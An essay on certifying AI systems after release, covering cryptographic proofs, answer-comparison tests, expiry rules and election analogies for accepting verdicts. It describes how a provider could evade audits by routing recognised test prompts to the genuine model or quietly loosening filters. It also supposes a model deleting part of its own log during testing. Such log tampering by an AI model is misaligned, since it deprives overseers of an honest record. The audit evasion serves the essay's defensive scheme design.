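*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check that a released model is the one that was tested. The developer rewrites the model as a long list of arithmetic conditions, runs the test and, for each answer, computes a proof that weights with the published hash satisfy the conditions. Anyone can check these proofs quickly. After release, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same weights. Challenging answers at random gives some assurance about the rest and takes far less computation than proving every answer.

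The main difficulty has been speed. The table draws on South and colleagues; *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which timed an older system called zkLLM; and *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a preprint by Song, an independent researcher.

| Source | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
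| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Song | Qwen3-0.6B, 600 million parameters | A random sample of the computation | 7.5 minutes | 0.01 seconds |

At the speed South and colleagues report, a 500-token answer from their tiny model would take 16 days to prove if the developer made the proofs one after another. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving 100 test answers of 500 tokens each would take 13 to 20 minutes. The Sable system does not yet hide the weights, but the paper reports a similar speed for FlashProve, which does. Proving the answers in a short test therefore looks practical, but proving every customer's answer does not, since Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times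 what an eight-GPU server needs to process the same input.

Most of these systems prove the computation of a simplified model that uses whole numbers, while the real service uses decimals and rounds them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) warns that a proof of a standardised re-run is not evidence that the original answer was produced that way. Song's system works with the model as the developer serves it, and commits the developer to the model's hidden instructions. To save time, it checks only a random sample of the computation. By default, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Reducing this tolerance to a tenth takes 6.6 times as much proving work. The proof does not cover filters that run as separate models unless the developer commits to them too.

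### Comparing answers

Comparing answers needs much less cooperation from the developer. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects around 10 answers to each from the public service and around 10 from a trusted copy of the model. The tester then counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If both sources run the same model, an answer from the service should resemble answers from the copy about as closely as it resembles others from the service. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the difference each time. The tester flags a possible mismatch if the real difference is larger than 95 percent of the recalculated ones.

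The test typically detected changes such as compression 77 percent of the time, with a 5 percent rate of false alarms. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 per service, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Checking for identical answers would not work, because a model's answers can vary even when it is set to choose the likeliest token every time. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model with this setting gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 runs.

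A provider that wants to cheat can make detection much harder. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when the provider used a compressed model for only a fifth of requests. A provider might also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports better results against partial substitution. Its method kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services tested. It took a few hundred requests, costing cents, to detect a provider that had replaced 10 percent of answers.

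A system can pass such a comparison even if it has changed. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78 percent of swaps to a different model but only 8 percent of small changes to the setting that controls how random the answers are. It was deliberately designed to catch swaps rather than these changes, but a certifier may care about both. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which compared resellers' services with the official models, cautions against treating a pass as certification of faithful service.

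Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of Lark, so the certifier would have to save answers from its examination and later compare them with the public service's answers. It should keep some of the prompts secret. If it recorded the original answers in an enclave, the developer would first see those prompts when they arrived at the public service among ordinary traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a daily comparison would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if Lark never changed, so the certifier should test again and ask the developer about an alarm before anyone suspends the certificate.

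### Same weights, different product

Suppose Lark's weights alone would give usable answers to 30 of the standard's 100 harmful requests under the best known attack. The filter blocks 28 of these, leaving the 2 that the certifier found. A month after release, customers complain about needless refusals, and the developer loosens the filter. It now blocks only 22, so 8 get through and Lark would fail, because the limit is 5. The filter also refuses only 1 of the 100 harmless questions instead of 4, so most customers think the product has improved.

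The weights still have the same hash, so an enclave that checks only the weights keeps signing answers, and the developer can still prove which weights it used. A comparison based on harmless prompts would probably miss the change too, because the filter rarely acts on such prompts.

The developer could also invalidate the certificate without changing the filter. If it switched on code execution, Lark could test and correct an attack program for a user who could not have made it work alone. The developer might also write new hidden instructions that make Lark treat every customer as a security professional. If it raised the limit on conversations from 50 messages to 500, an attacker could spend far longer trying to get past Lark's refusals.

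One way to check is to fingerprint the whole configuration, including filters, instructions, tools and limits. Microsoft already does part of this on its Azure cloud service, where the attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

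A fingerprint of the whole system would change constantly. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from OpenAI under six model names, keeping the prompt and settings fixed. Each response came with an identifier for the configuration that produced it. The most stable name returned 37 different identifiers and the least stable returned 223. Four of the six names, including the most stable, contained a date that was supposed to fix the version. OpenAI does not explain exactly what the identifier covers, so many of the changes may have been routine server work. A certificate that lapsed at every such change would be useless. The certificate therefore has to list the parts of the system that matter for its safety claim, and the developer has to report changes to those parts.

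### Expiry and re-examination

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important condition for their validity fails. They would combine periodic examinations with reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. For Lark, the rules might be:

| Event | Effect on the certificate | What the certifier does |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the weights | Does not cover the new version | Examines the new version in full |
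| The developer adds a tool, loosens the filter, rewrites the instructions or raises a usage limit | Does not cover the changed product until the certifier approves it | Repeats the standard's 200 requests and the attacks that the change could affect |
| The developer changes its servers | Stays in force | Compares answers from before and after |
| Someone publishes a working jailbreak, or Lark contributes to a serious incident | The certifier may suspend it | Investigates within a week |
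| Three months pass | Stays in force if Lark passes a retest | Tries attacks discovered since the last test |
| A year passes | Expires | Examines Lark in full |

Even an unchanged product needs retesting, because attackers learn. Desai describes a commercial scheme that already does this, offered jointly by the company AIUC and the American accountants' association, AICPA. It combines an established type of examination of a company's security controls with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of AI agents and quarterly retests. If a fault appears on a random day, the next quarterly test is about 45 days away on average, so the certifier also needs to hear about changes and incidents as they happen.

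Frequent releases make certification expensive. If a developer changed the weights every month and each version needed a full examination at the lowest assurance level, costing $300,000 to $600,000, the bill would be $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. A frontier developer could pay that. Time is the greater problem, because an examination takes weeks and the developer might replace the version before the verdict. Following the rules in the table would cost less if most changes are small. With two new sets of weights and ten smaller changes a year, and an assumed $30,000 per partial examination, the total would be $0.9 million to $1.5 million, plus the cost of the quarterly retests.

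The lower price also gives the developer a reason to describe a large change as a small one. The certifier should therefore decide which category each change belongs to, and should be able to read the developer's log of changes. If a comparison test gives an unexplained result, the certifier would have reason to check whether a change is missing from the log.

Urgent repairs need a separate rule, because the developer might delay fixing a jailbreak if every change to the filter suspended the certificate. The rule could let the developer tighten the filter immediately and keep the certificate for two weeks while the certifier repeats the tests. These would have to include the harmless questions, since a hasty repair could make Lark refuse more than the 10 that the standard allows. Customers would also need a public register showing whether the certificate is valid, because a certification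 mark can easily stay on a product page after the certificate no longer applies.

### Repetition by a second certifier

A rival developer or a foreign government may distrust any certifier that Lark's developer has chosen. Either could ask for a second examination by a certifier it chooses itself, as aviation authorities outside the United States did their own reviews of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The rival would not have to trust the first certifier if the second certifier checked for itself everything it relied on. The second certifier would have to confirm the configuration's fingerprint and run the test on that version itself. It would need its own harmful requests, because the developer may have trained Lark to refuse the first certifier's. It would also need the right to publish its verdict, and accounts that the developer could not recognise for checking the public service. If it only read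 the first certifier's transcripts and agreed with them, the rival would still be trusting the first certifier not to have altered them.

A developer will hesitate to give a rival's certifier access to its weights. An enclave lets that certifier receive the score without seeing them. In the design by Trask and colleagues, each party checks the attestation for itself. If outsiders can rebuild the software exactly from its source code, one honest outsider can expose a substitution by finding and publishing a mismatch. In Trask and colleagues' experiment with Google, the two evaluators tested the same model but asked different questions, so neither confirmed the other's result.

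The rival also has to trust the hardware. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and a Chinese government agency might trust their attestations no more than it trusts an American certifier. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test separately on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts, but a flaw in any one of these enclaves could then leak the weights or the questions. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require choosing a manufacturer to trust, but they may not cover the filters. Neither method can replace interviews or incident logs, so for claims about internal use the company would have to let the rival's certifier inside.

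Two honest certifiers can disagree by chance. Suppose each draws 100 new harmful requests from the same large pool, and Lark gives usable answers to 4 percent of the requests in it. Each certifier then has a 21 percent chance of seeing more than 5 usable answers and failing Lark, so in about a third of cases one would pass it and the other would fail it. The developer would cite the pass, and the rival would cite the failure. The two parties could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to combine the results, so that Lark passes if it gives no more than 10 usable answers to the 200 requests.

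## When a losing party accepts the verdict

If Lark's developer and its rival agree to combine the results of two examinations, they will know which of them has won, but the loser may still refuse to accept the result. Suppose Lark gives 11 usable answers to the 200 requests, one more than the agreed limit. Lark has failed, but its developer can still release the finished product where no law makes release depend on passing.

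### Believing, obeying and keeping quiet

Accepting a verdict means complying with it, whether or not one believes it. Merely making no effort to overturn the verdict is not the same as accepting it.

A losing party can believe a verdict, obey it or stop contesting it, and can do any one of these without the other two. Lark's managers might privately agree that the safeguards are too weak, yet release the product and call the certifier incompetent because a rival is launching next week. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models on the government's orders while publicly disputing the reasons. If Lark passes, a cloud company that campaigned against the release might still think the certificate is wrong and keep blocking Lark from its own network, but drop the campaign because a lawsuit would cost more than it could win.

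Outsiders can easily mistake such silence for acceptance, but the campaign may resume as soon as an accident makes it popular again. Obedience from a developer that doesn't believe the verdict is more useful to the public, since a system that stays off the market can't harm customers. But the developer will probably obey only as long as it has some other reason to.

### A developer's calculation

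Suppose a developer thinks its system is safe with probability 0.7, and that the certifier fails 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 100 such systems, 70 would be safe and 30 unsafe. The certifier would fail 7 of the safe ones and 27 of the unsafe ones, so only 7 of the 34 failed systems would be safe. If its system fails, the developer should therefore lower its probability that the system is safe from 0.7 to about 0.21.

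A more suspicious developer also starts at 0.7 and reads the same verdict. It differs only in thinking that the certifier is so afraid of blame that it fails 60 percent of safe systems. It would expect 42 of every 69 failed systems to be safe, so its belief that its own system is safe falls only to about 0.61.

Whether each developer releases the system after it fails the examination depends on what the developer stands to gain or lose. Suppose a developer gains 100 by releasing a safe system, loses 150 by releasing an unsafe one, and gains nothing by holding back. Before the examination, both developers would expect to gain 25 by releasing. After the failure, the trusting developer would expect to lose about 99 (7/34 × 100 − 27/34 × 150), so it would hold back voluntarily. The suspicious developer would still expect to gain about 2, so it would release unless the penalty for doing so exceeded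 that gain.

A developer seldom bears all the harm its product does. If an intruder uses Lark to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. If the developer bears only 10 of the 150, even the trusting developer gains about 13 by releasing a system it believes is probably unsafe.

| How the developer sees the certifier | Belief that the system is safe after a failure | Gain from release if the developer bears all the harm | Gain from release if it bears only 10 |
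|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 10 percent of safe systems | 0.21 | −99 | 13 |
| Fails 60 percent of safe systems | 0.61 | 2 | 57 |

Credibility and enforcement therefore solve different problems. A trusting developer that bears little of the harm already believes the verdict, so better evidence won't stop it from releasing the system. It needs a penalty or liability for more of the harm. A suspicious developer that would bear all the harm might need only a good reason to trust the certifier more.

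But enforcement can't make up for a bad certifier, because a large enough penalty makes developers obey wrong verdicts too. If the certifier really does fail 60 percent of safe systems, holding back all 69 systems it fails prevents 4,050 in harm (27 × 150) but gives up 4,200 in benefits (42 × 100). If the developers' earnings reflect what the products are worth to the public, everyone would be slightly better off ignoring this certifier. With the better certifier, the lost benefits would be only 700.

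Even a credible certifier may not persuade a developer that is very sure of its product. A developer that trusts the certifier and bears all the harm would still release after a failure if its initial confidence in the product was above about 0.93. That much confidence would not be unusual in a company that has tested a system for months and wants to sell it. A second failure would help if the certifiers make unrelated mistakes, because the two together would lower an initial confidence of 0.95 to about 0.19.

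### When a neutral party is not believed

A suspicious developer fears that the certifier would rather refuse certification too often than too rarely. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) uses a model of war and peace to show that such a fear can be reasonable even if the third party is neutral.

Two countries dispute a territory. One holds most of it and would be content to keep things as they are, but it doesn't know whether the other would fight for a larger share. A mediator has some imperfect information about this and can share it before the contented country makes an offer. She faces no penalty for lying, and no one can check what she says. If the contented country believes her warning that its opponent will fight, it offers more, and war becomes less likely. A mediator who cares only about preventing war therefore has a reason to give that warning whatever she knows, so the country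 has no grounds for believing it.

Suppose the mediator thinks the opponent is probably unwilling to fight. If the country believes what she tells it, the risk of war under Kydd's illustrative values is 20 percent when she says what she thinks and about 3 percent when she lies.

To be believable, she also has to want the country she is advising to keep more of the territory, so that she loses something when it concedes needlessly. In the same illustration, she has to care about the territory at least 78 percent as much as that country does, but no more than 138 percent. Above that, she would hide a real danger to prevent a concession. Kydd uses this reasoning to explain why Argentina's leader dismissed an American warning in 1982 that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the Americans sympathised with Britain. In 1999 Serbia's leader accepted NATO's terms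 after Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned him of a ground invasion. (Kydd acknowledges that another scholar disputes this reading of the Serbian case.)

If the public blames a certifier for every accident but never for keeping a useful product off the market, the certifier is in a similar position to Kydd's neutral mediator, and a developer will learn little from its refusals. One remedy is to use a certifier that wants AI products to succeed. Another is to penalize wrong refusals as heavily as wrong passes, for example by having an overseer count both against the certifier. Kydd notes that someone with no stake in the listener's decision, such as a stranger asked for the time, has no reason to mislead. His neutral mediator does have a stake, because she badly wants to avoid a war.

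The model also shows why a certifier has to do its own testing. A country that would bluff to its opponent would bluff to the mediator too, so a mediator who only passes on messages adds nothing. Likewise, a rival that distrusts Lark's developer will learn little from a certifier that only repeats the developer's test results.

But a certifier, unlike Kydd's mediator, can often prove what it says. If it has found a jailbreak, it can repeat the attack in front of the developer's engineers, who then don't have to trust it. Kydd's model therefore applies best to judgements that nobody can demonstrate, such as the claim that a system might one day subvert its developer. The model is also a poor guide to choosing a certifier for several audiences, because the mediator advises only one country, while a certifier has to convince customers and rivals as well as the developer. If the certifier is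 known to favour releases, the developer will take its refusals seriously, but the public may doubt its certificates.

### Lenient certifiers and close results

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in elections, where the incumbent may refuse to leave office after losing and the opposition may refuse to accept defeat. *The Dilemma of Compliance* (Chernykh 2024) reports that political parties challenged the results of more than a quarter of elections between 2012 and 2022.

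*Third-party actors and the success of democracy* (2015) models how electoral commissions, courts and observers affect politicians' willingness to comply with election results. Chernykh and Svolik find that these third parties can affect compliance without being impartial, and that the ones acceptable to both sides are moderately biased towards the incumbent.

Such a bias could help in AI in at least one way, which the developer's calculation illustrates. Suppose a lenient certifier fails only 60 percent of unsafe systems and 2 percent of safe ones. If it refuses a certificate, a developer that trusts it becomes much less confident that its system is safe, and its estimate of that probability falls from 0.7 to about 0.07. Even a developer that bears only 10 of the harm would then lose about 2 by releasing, so it holds back even without a penalty. Kydd cites a related argument by another political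 scientist, Randall Calvert, that advice is highly informative when it goes against the adviser's known leaning.

The disadvantage of leniency is that more unsafe systems pass. Of the 30 unsafe systems in every 100, the lenient certifier passes 12 and the strict one passes 3. But if nobody punishes defiance, developers that bear only 10 of the harm will ignore the strict certifier and release all 30 unsafe systems. The lenient certifier is then better for safety, but the strict one is better if the penalty for defiance is larger than 13. The comparison assumes that the lenient certifier treats every developer alike. If it is lenient only with clients whose fees it wants to keep, rivals and the public have little reason to accept its verdicts.

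Chernykh and Svolik find that third parties are most useful in close elections, where the threat of a confrontation is not enough to make the loser comply. If Lark answered 90 of the 100 harmful requests, the developer could hardly deny that it had failed, and if it answered none, a rival would have little to complain about. The certifier's decision matters most when Lark gives 5 or 6 usable answers. But chance also affects these results most, and retesting Lark with new requests may not settle them the way a recount of the same ballots would.

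Winners may also want a third party. In Chernykh and Svolik's model, incumbents adopt one with real influence when they fear that a narrow victory might lead to a damaging confrontation. Marinov and Hyde (2014) point out in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* that a leader in a new democracy may gain little by holding a clean election, because the opposition is likely to allege fraud anyway. Reputable observers help citizens act together against real fraud, and they discredit protests by losers of clean elections. A developer with a safe product might seek certification for the same reason if it expected lawsuits and hostile campaigns. If it expected no such trouble, it would have less reason to risk being refused.

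The analogy with elections is limited because an honest vote count determines who should govern, while a certifier's verdict does not determine whether a system is safe. If the verdict is wrong, the public can suffer even though everyone accepted it.

### Why a powerful loser obeys

Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, asks why a ruler would hold elections and leave office after losing one when no higher authority can enforce the result. He argues that elections help people to act together. The threat of rebellion could explain why a ruler leaves, but if people can threaten to rebel over a stolen election, they could also do so over bad government, and it isn't clear why they need elections.

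Fearon's earlier working paper, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), sets out the steps in a model where a ruler divides a fixed sum each year between herself and the citizens, and each citizen sees only his own share. Protesting is costly, and the ruler falls only if enough people protest. If small protests go unnoticed, she can cheat people one at a time without provoking a large one. The citizens then end up with nothing in any stable and peaceful outcome. With elections, everyone can see whether she held the vote on time and whether she left after losing. Each citizen also knows that the others have seen it, so they can all rebel at once. The vote also combines what each citizen knows privately about her conduct.

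The ruler complies because she would otherwise lose office and the income that comes with it. Suppose she divides 100 a year and values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. If she takes everything, she gets 100 once and loses office. Keeping 10 a year indefinitely is also worth 100 to her, so the citizens can hold her to a share of 10. If she valued each year's income at only half of the previous year's, they would have to let her keep 50.

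A published refusal to certify Lark could work like a lost election. Several customers, insurers and cloud companies might already doubt Lark privately, but none of them would want to be the only one to drop it. Once the refusal is published, they all know that the others have seen the same verdict. It also has to be clear what counts as defiance. If the developer can make a trivial change and sell the product as Lark 2.1, nobody knows whether the others will treat this as a breach.

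Judging by the model, a developer is more likely to comply if it plans to sell many more products, because it will need its good standing. That standing matters less to a company that is close to bankruptcy or expects its next AI system to put it permanently ahead of its rivals. Compliance also depends on the customers' interests. In the model, citizens rebel only if good government is worth enough to them to justify protesting. A business that saves a lot of money by using Lark, and wouldn't suffer from the break-ins it makes possible, has no comparable reason to give it up.

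Fearon considers two threats to this arrangement. A faction that controls the army may prefer to fight if it loses an election, and subtle fraud may leave citizens without a clear signal to act on. For AI, the closest equivalent to the army is a government that backs the developer and could protect it from penalties. A developer that quietly loosens Lark's filter after certification creates the same uncertainty as subtle fraud.

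Publicity also has less effect on a very strong party. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a ruler who needs help from two supporters and has promised to pay both. Suppose he has promised each 6, and survival is worth 15 to him. If he pays both, he keeps 3. If he secretly cheats one, he saves 6 but loses her help, so he gains by cheating if his chance of surviving with only the other's help is above 60 percent. An institution such as a legislature, where each supporter can see whether he has paid the other, removes the temptation because both would desert him if he cheated either.

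But suppose each supporter gains 10 if he survives and loses 8 by helping him. If one supporter's help gives him more than an 80 percent chance of surviving, each will help him even when she knows he has cheated the other. In this example, the institution changes his behaviour only if that chance is between 60 and 80 percent. Below 60 percent, he is weak enough that he keeps his promise even without the institution.

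Customers may stay with a dominant AI developer after it defies a certifier, because each would be worse off without the product even if some other customers left. A published refusal to certify is therefore more likely to restrain a moderately strong developer than a dominant one, which may obey only if a government is willing to punish it.

### Five conditions and where they fail

The designer of a certification scheme could try to make acceptance more likely in five ways: fix the criteria before the result is known, let both sides choose the certifier, give the loser evidence it can check, attach serious consequences to defiance, and make losing tolerable.

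Fixing the criteria before testing deprives the loser of its easiest complaint, that the certifier changed the rules to get the result it wanted. The parties can also agree more easily at that stage, because a developer that doesn't know how Lark will do has to weigh its risk of failing against the benefit of holding rivals to the same limit. This works less well if one side can guess the result. For example, a developer whose private tests have found 8 usable answers will hold out for a limit of 10.

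An agreed standard fails completely if the examination reveals a danger that nobody wrote into it. Suppose Lark gives only 2 usable answers but deletes part of its own log during the test. It has passed under the agreed criteria, and if the certifier refuses anyway, the developer can truthfully say that the rules have changed. The parties could let the certifier suspend its verdict when it finds an unforeseen hazard, but the developer would then be less certain what it must do to pass.

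The loser will find it harder to call a certifier biased if both sides chose it. A joint choice can also help the stronger side make its promises believable. Magaloni (2010) describes how authoritarian rulers can bind themselves by handing the running of elections to an independent body, as Mexico did in the 1990s. Similarly, a developer could let its critics help choose the certifier and give up the right to dismiss that certifier.

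The two sides may, however, reject everyone who has ever taken a position on the issue, leaving only people who know too little about it. Kydd points out that mediators who know the other side well have often come to share its preferences. Similarly, specialists who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. A joint choice also does little to bind anyone who had no part in it. If an American developer and American officials agree on a certifier, that gives a Chinese ministry that fears the system no more reason to trust the verdict.

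A losing party needs to trust the certifier less when it can check the evidence itself. The suspicious developer thought most of the certifier's refusals were false alarms. If the certifier hands over the 11 usable answers and the technique that produced them, the developer's engineers can repeat the attack within a day and confirm that the answers are real. They may still argue about whether 11 is too many.

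But some true findings are hard to repeat. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in 1 conversation out of 3,000, and the developer runs 300 conversations to check, it has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. It may then conclude in good faith that the certifier made an error. Other findings depend on secrets, such as classified knowledge about weapons, that the certifier may not be allowed to show the developer. And a developer that bears little of the harm may confirm the evidence, believe it and release the system anyway.

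A penalty for defiance can deter the trusting developer that bears only 10 of the harm, but it has to be likely as well as large. That developer gains about 13 by defying the verdict. A fine of 60 that the authorities impose one time in five has an expected cost of 12, so it would not be enough. No fine will work if the government that should impose it wants the system released.

Penalties can also discourage developers from joining a voluntary scheme. A developer that bears only 10 of the harm expects to gain 67 by releasing its system without examination. If it joins the scheme and obeys the better certifier, it expects to gain only about 63, because it will sometimes have to withhold the system. Joining would be worthwhile only if the certificate provided at least 4 in extra sales or lower insurance costs.

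The last condition is that losing must be tolerable. After a refusal, the developer might be able to repair the system and try again, or release it to a limited group of customers. Fearon finds that a party system in which today's losers may win later can restore compliance even when the ruling faction could fight. Suppose an AI developer has an even chance of passing a retest, and a later release would be worth 70 to it. Waiting is then worth 35 on average. The trusting developer would gain only 13 by defying the verdict, so it prefers to wait. The suspicious developer expects 57 from an immediate release, so it would still rather defy the verdict.

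An older argument about elections by the political scientist Adam Przeworski suggests how much a powerful party must be offered to accept a verdict. In Fearon's version, each party compares its chance of winning elections with its chance of taking power by force. If fighting would destroy 20 percent of what the parties are fighting over, a party certain to win the fight will accept elections only if it expects to win at least 80 percent of them. Similarly, a developer that can release whenever it likes may accept a certifier that passes most of its systems but reject one that passes half, unless it would lose much more than 20 percent by defying the certifier. But Fearon objects that, on this account, a coin toss would settle who governs as well as an election would. In the same way, every developer could accept a certification scheme even if its verdicts had no connection to safety.

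The chance of a later release is also worth less in a close race. If a rival would take most of the market during the delay, the later release might be worth only 20. A 50% chance of it would then be worth 10, less than the 13 the trusting developer gains by defying the verdict now. Unlimited retests would make waiting more attractive, but they would also let an unsafe system pass by luck. A limited release doesn't work as a compromise if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the first users can copy them and nobody can take the copies back.

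## Contested verdicts in elections, nuclear inspection and aviation

Few powerful AI developers have had to accept an adverse verdict, because hardly any outside body can issue a binding one. Elections, nuclear inspections and aircraft certification offer more examples. Presidents who commanded armies lost elections in Nicaragua in 1990 and Côte d'Ivoire in 2010; the first accepted defeat and the second refused. North Korea shut out nuclear inspectors in 1993, and in 2019 foreign regulators stopped relying on an American certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX. These cases show how the parties treated the evidence, but they can't show how often losers comply, because they are famous for their high stakes and so may not be typical.

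### Nicaragua, 1990

Daniel Ortega's Sandinista government had come to power in a revolution in 1979 and was fighting the US-backed Contra rebels. Under a regional peace plan, it called early elections and invited observers from the United Nations, the Organization of American States (OAS) and the Carter Center, former US President Jimmy Carter's nonprofit. The observers could not annul the vote, and the magazine Envío noted at the time that it was unclear whether they were there only to report or also to pass judgement. Both sides wanted them anyway. *Redefining Sovereignty, Consolidating a Network* (Santa-Cruz, 2004) quotes an adviser to the opposition as saying that it would not have taken part without observers. The government expected to win and hoped the observers' approval would help the revolution survive.

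The observers in Nicaragua settled several disputes before anyone knew the result. Voters had to dip a finger in indelible ink to prevent double voting, but on election morning a report spread that the ink washed off. McCoy, who represented the Carter Center there, recalls in *Nicaragua* (2025) that the observers tested the ink and found that bleach removed it. They called in the heads of both campaigns, who agreed to continue as long as nothing else suggested that people were voting twice. If the observers had kept quiet until the evening, the loser would have had a good reason to reject the count. The UN mission had also published its assessment of the campaign three days before the vote, so nobody could claim that it had approved the campaign because it liked the winner.

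The observers also had their own estimate of the result. In a quick count, they go to a random sample of polling stations, wait for officials to count the votes there, and send in the figures. *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count*, a guide from NDI, an American organisation that supports elections abroad, explains that this measures actual votes, whereas people may misreport their vote in an exit poll. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chamorro Wins in Nicaragua* (1990), UN monitors had figures from 300 of the country's 4,391 polling places three hours after voting ended. Violeta Chamorro, the opposition candidate, led Ortega by 56 percent to 40.

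The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the number of polling places sampled and how much their results differ. Suppose Chamorro's share had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across polling places. At the 99 percent confidence level that NDI calls standard practice for election observers, the margin of error would be 2.58 × 15 ÷ √300, or about 2.2 points. Chamorro's estimated lead was 16 points, so Ortega had no realistic chance of having won. The final count gave Chamorro 54.7 percent and Ortega 40.8.

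Ortega had already heard the news from his own side. The Los Angeles Times' *Sandinistas Conclude They Lost Touch With Populace* reports that a party pollster gave him returns from a sample of 55,000 voters, also about three hours after the polls closed. His campaign chief objected that more than a million votes were still uncounted. That objection has little force against a well-chosen sample, because the uncounted votes should resemble the counted ones. It would be a good objection to a count of whichever results came in first, since those might come mostly from cities, for example. The order in which results arrive can mislead experienced observers too. In Bolivia in 2019, the OAS drew attention to a jump in the president's share late in the count, but correcting either of two errors in the calculation removes the apparent jump.

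For several hours the public knew almost nothing, because the electoral council had published a few early results and then stopped. The observers suspected a deliberate delay. The UN and the OAS did not publish their own figures because, according to ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, they had promised to consult the council first. Around midnight Carter and the heads of the other two missions met Ortega at his campaign headquarters, where his supporters were already celebrating, and told him he had lost. He agreed to speed up the official count if Chamorro promised not to claim victory before the council published results. She spoke after 2 a.m. and said only that she was ahead. Ortega conceded at about six.

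Ortega's pollster had told him the same thing as the quick count, so ACE Project's account, which credits the count with convincing the governing party, is probably too simple. The observers' count may have mattered more because it showed Ortega that others knew the result and that he could not hide it. The Sandinistas also still had a lot of influence after losing. They won 39 seats in the National Assembly, and Carter sponsored talks in which the two sides agreed on how to deal with the Contras, the Sandinista-led army and the land that the revolution had redistributed. Ortega told his followers that they would "continue governing from below", and he was elected president again in 2006.

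In 1996, despite his earlier concession, Ortega at first refused to accept preliminary results that showed him losing, but his party later agreed to abide by the official count, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sandinistas Agree to Accept Vote Count in Nicaragua, Carter Says*. In 2011, when he was back in office, the Carter Center decided against sending a full observation team because the rules were restrictive, according to the Carter Center's *Nicaragua*.

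### Côte d'Ivoire, 2010

The UN had more authority in Côte d'Ivoire than it had in Nicaragua. The country's leaders had asked it to certify their elections as part of a peace agreement in 2005, and in 2007 the Security Council gave this task to the Secretary-General's envoy. Choi Young-jin, who held the post in 2010, drew up five criteria in consultation with the parties. They are listed in Choi (2010), in *Statement on the Certification of the Result of the Second Round*:

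- a secure environment in which candidates and voters could take part
- an inclusive process
- fair access to state media
- a credible voters' list that all parties accepted
- a transparent count, whose results everyone accepted or challenged peacefully through the proper channels

Under the last criterion, a loser could challenge the results through the proper channels and obtain a ruling that contradicted the certifier's. The criteria did not establish whose decision would then be final.

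President Laurent Gbagbo faced Alassane Ouattara in a run-off on 28 November. The envoy describes three separate checks in *Statement on the Second Round of the Presidential Election* (Choi, 2010). On election night, 721 UN staff each phoned in the results posted at a different preselected polling station. Over the next two days, 19 others collected the totals from the regional electoral commissions. Another 120 trained staff worked in shifts to examine some 20,000 tally sheets for missing signatures and signs of manipulation. They threw some out, then checked whether the rejected sheets came mostly from particular regions, which might have biased the result, and found that they did not. All three methods gave similar percentages and showed that Ouattara had won.

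The country's own institutions disagreed with each other:

| Body | Ouattara | Gbagbo | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Electoral Commission, 2 December | 54.10% | 45.90% | Over 81% |
| Constitutional Council, 3 December | 48.55% | 51.45% | 71.28% |

The Council ruled that the Commission had missed a three-day deadline, and it cancelled the votes from several northern areas. The difference in turnout implies that the Council removed about one vote in eight. More than nine in ten of those votes must have been for Ouattara for the shares to change as they did.

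Choi rejected the ruling on the day it came out and tested Gbagbo's complaints. Gbagbo's camp said that violence had kept people in the north from voting. Choi replied that turnout had been too high for that, and that a map of police reports showed fewer violent acts in the north than in the west. Gbagbo's camp also complained that its representatives had not signed some northern tally sheets. Choi did not accept that this made the sheets invalid, but he removed every unsigned sheet from the disputed areas and counted again, and Ouattara still won. An AI certifier could do the same. If a developer says that ten of the harmful requests in a test were unrealistic, the certifier can leave them out and report whether the system still fails.

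Choi's answer to the legal question was less convincing. He argued that he did not have to follow the Constitutional Council because the government had accepted his role as certifier. Gbagbo could reply that the government had not agreed to let a foreign official overrule the country's highest electoral court. Choi was almost certainly right about who had won, but before the vote the parties should have settled whose decision would prevail.

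Gbagbo kept control of the presidency and much of the army, and both men took the oath of office. The UN, the African Union and neighbouring countries backed Ouattara, and the regional central bank cut Gbagbo off from the state's accounts, but he still refused to leave. About 3,000 people died in the conflict that followed. UN and French helicopters attacked Gbagbo's heavy weapons, and Ouattara's forces captured him in April 2011. The next month the Constitutional Council proclaimed Ouattara president.

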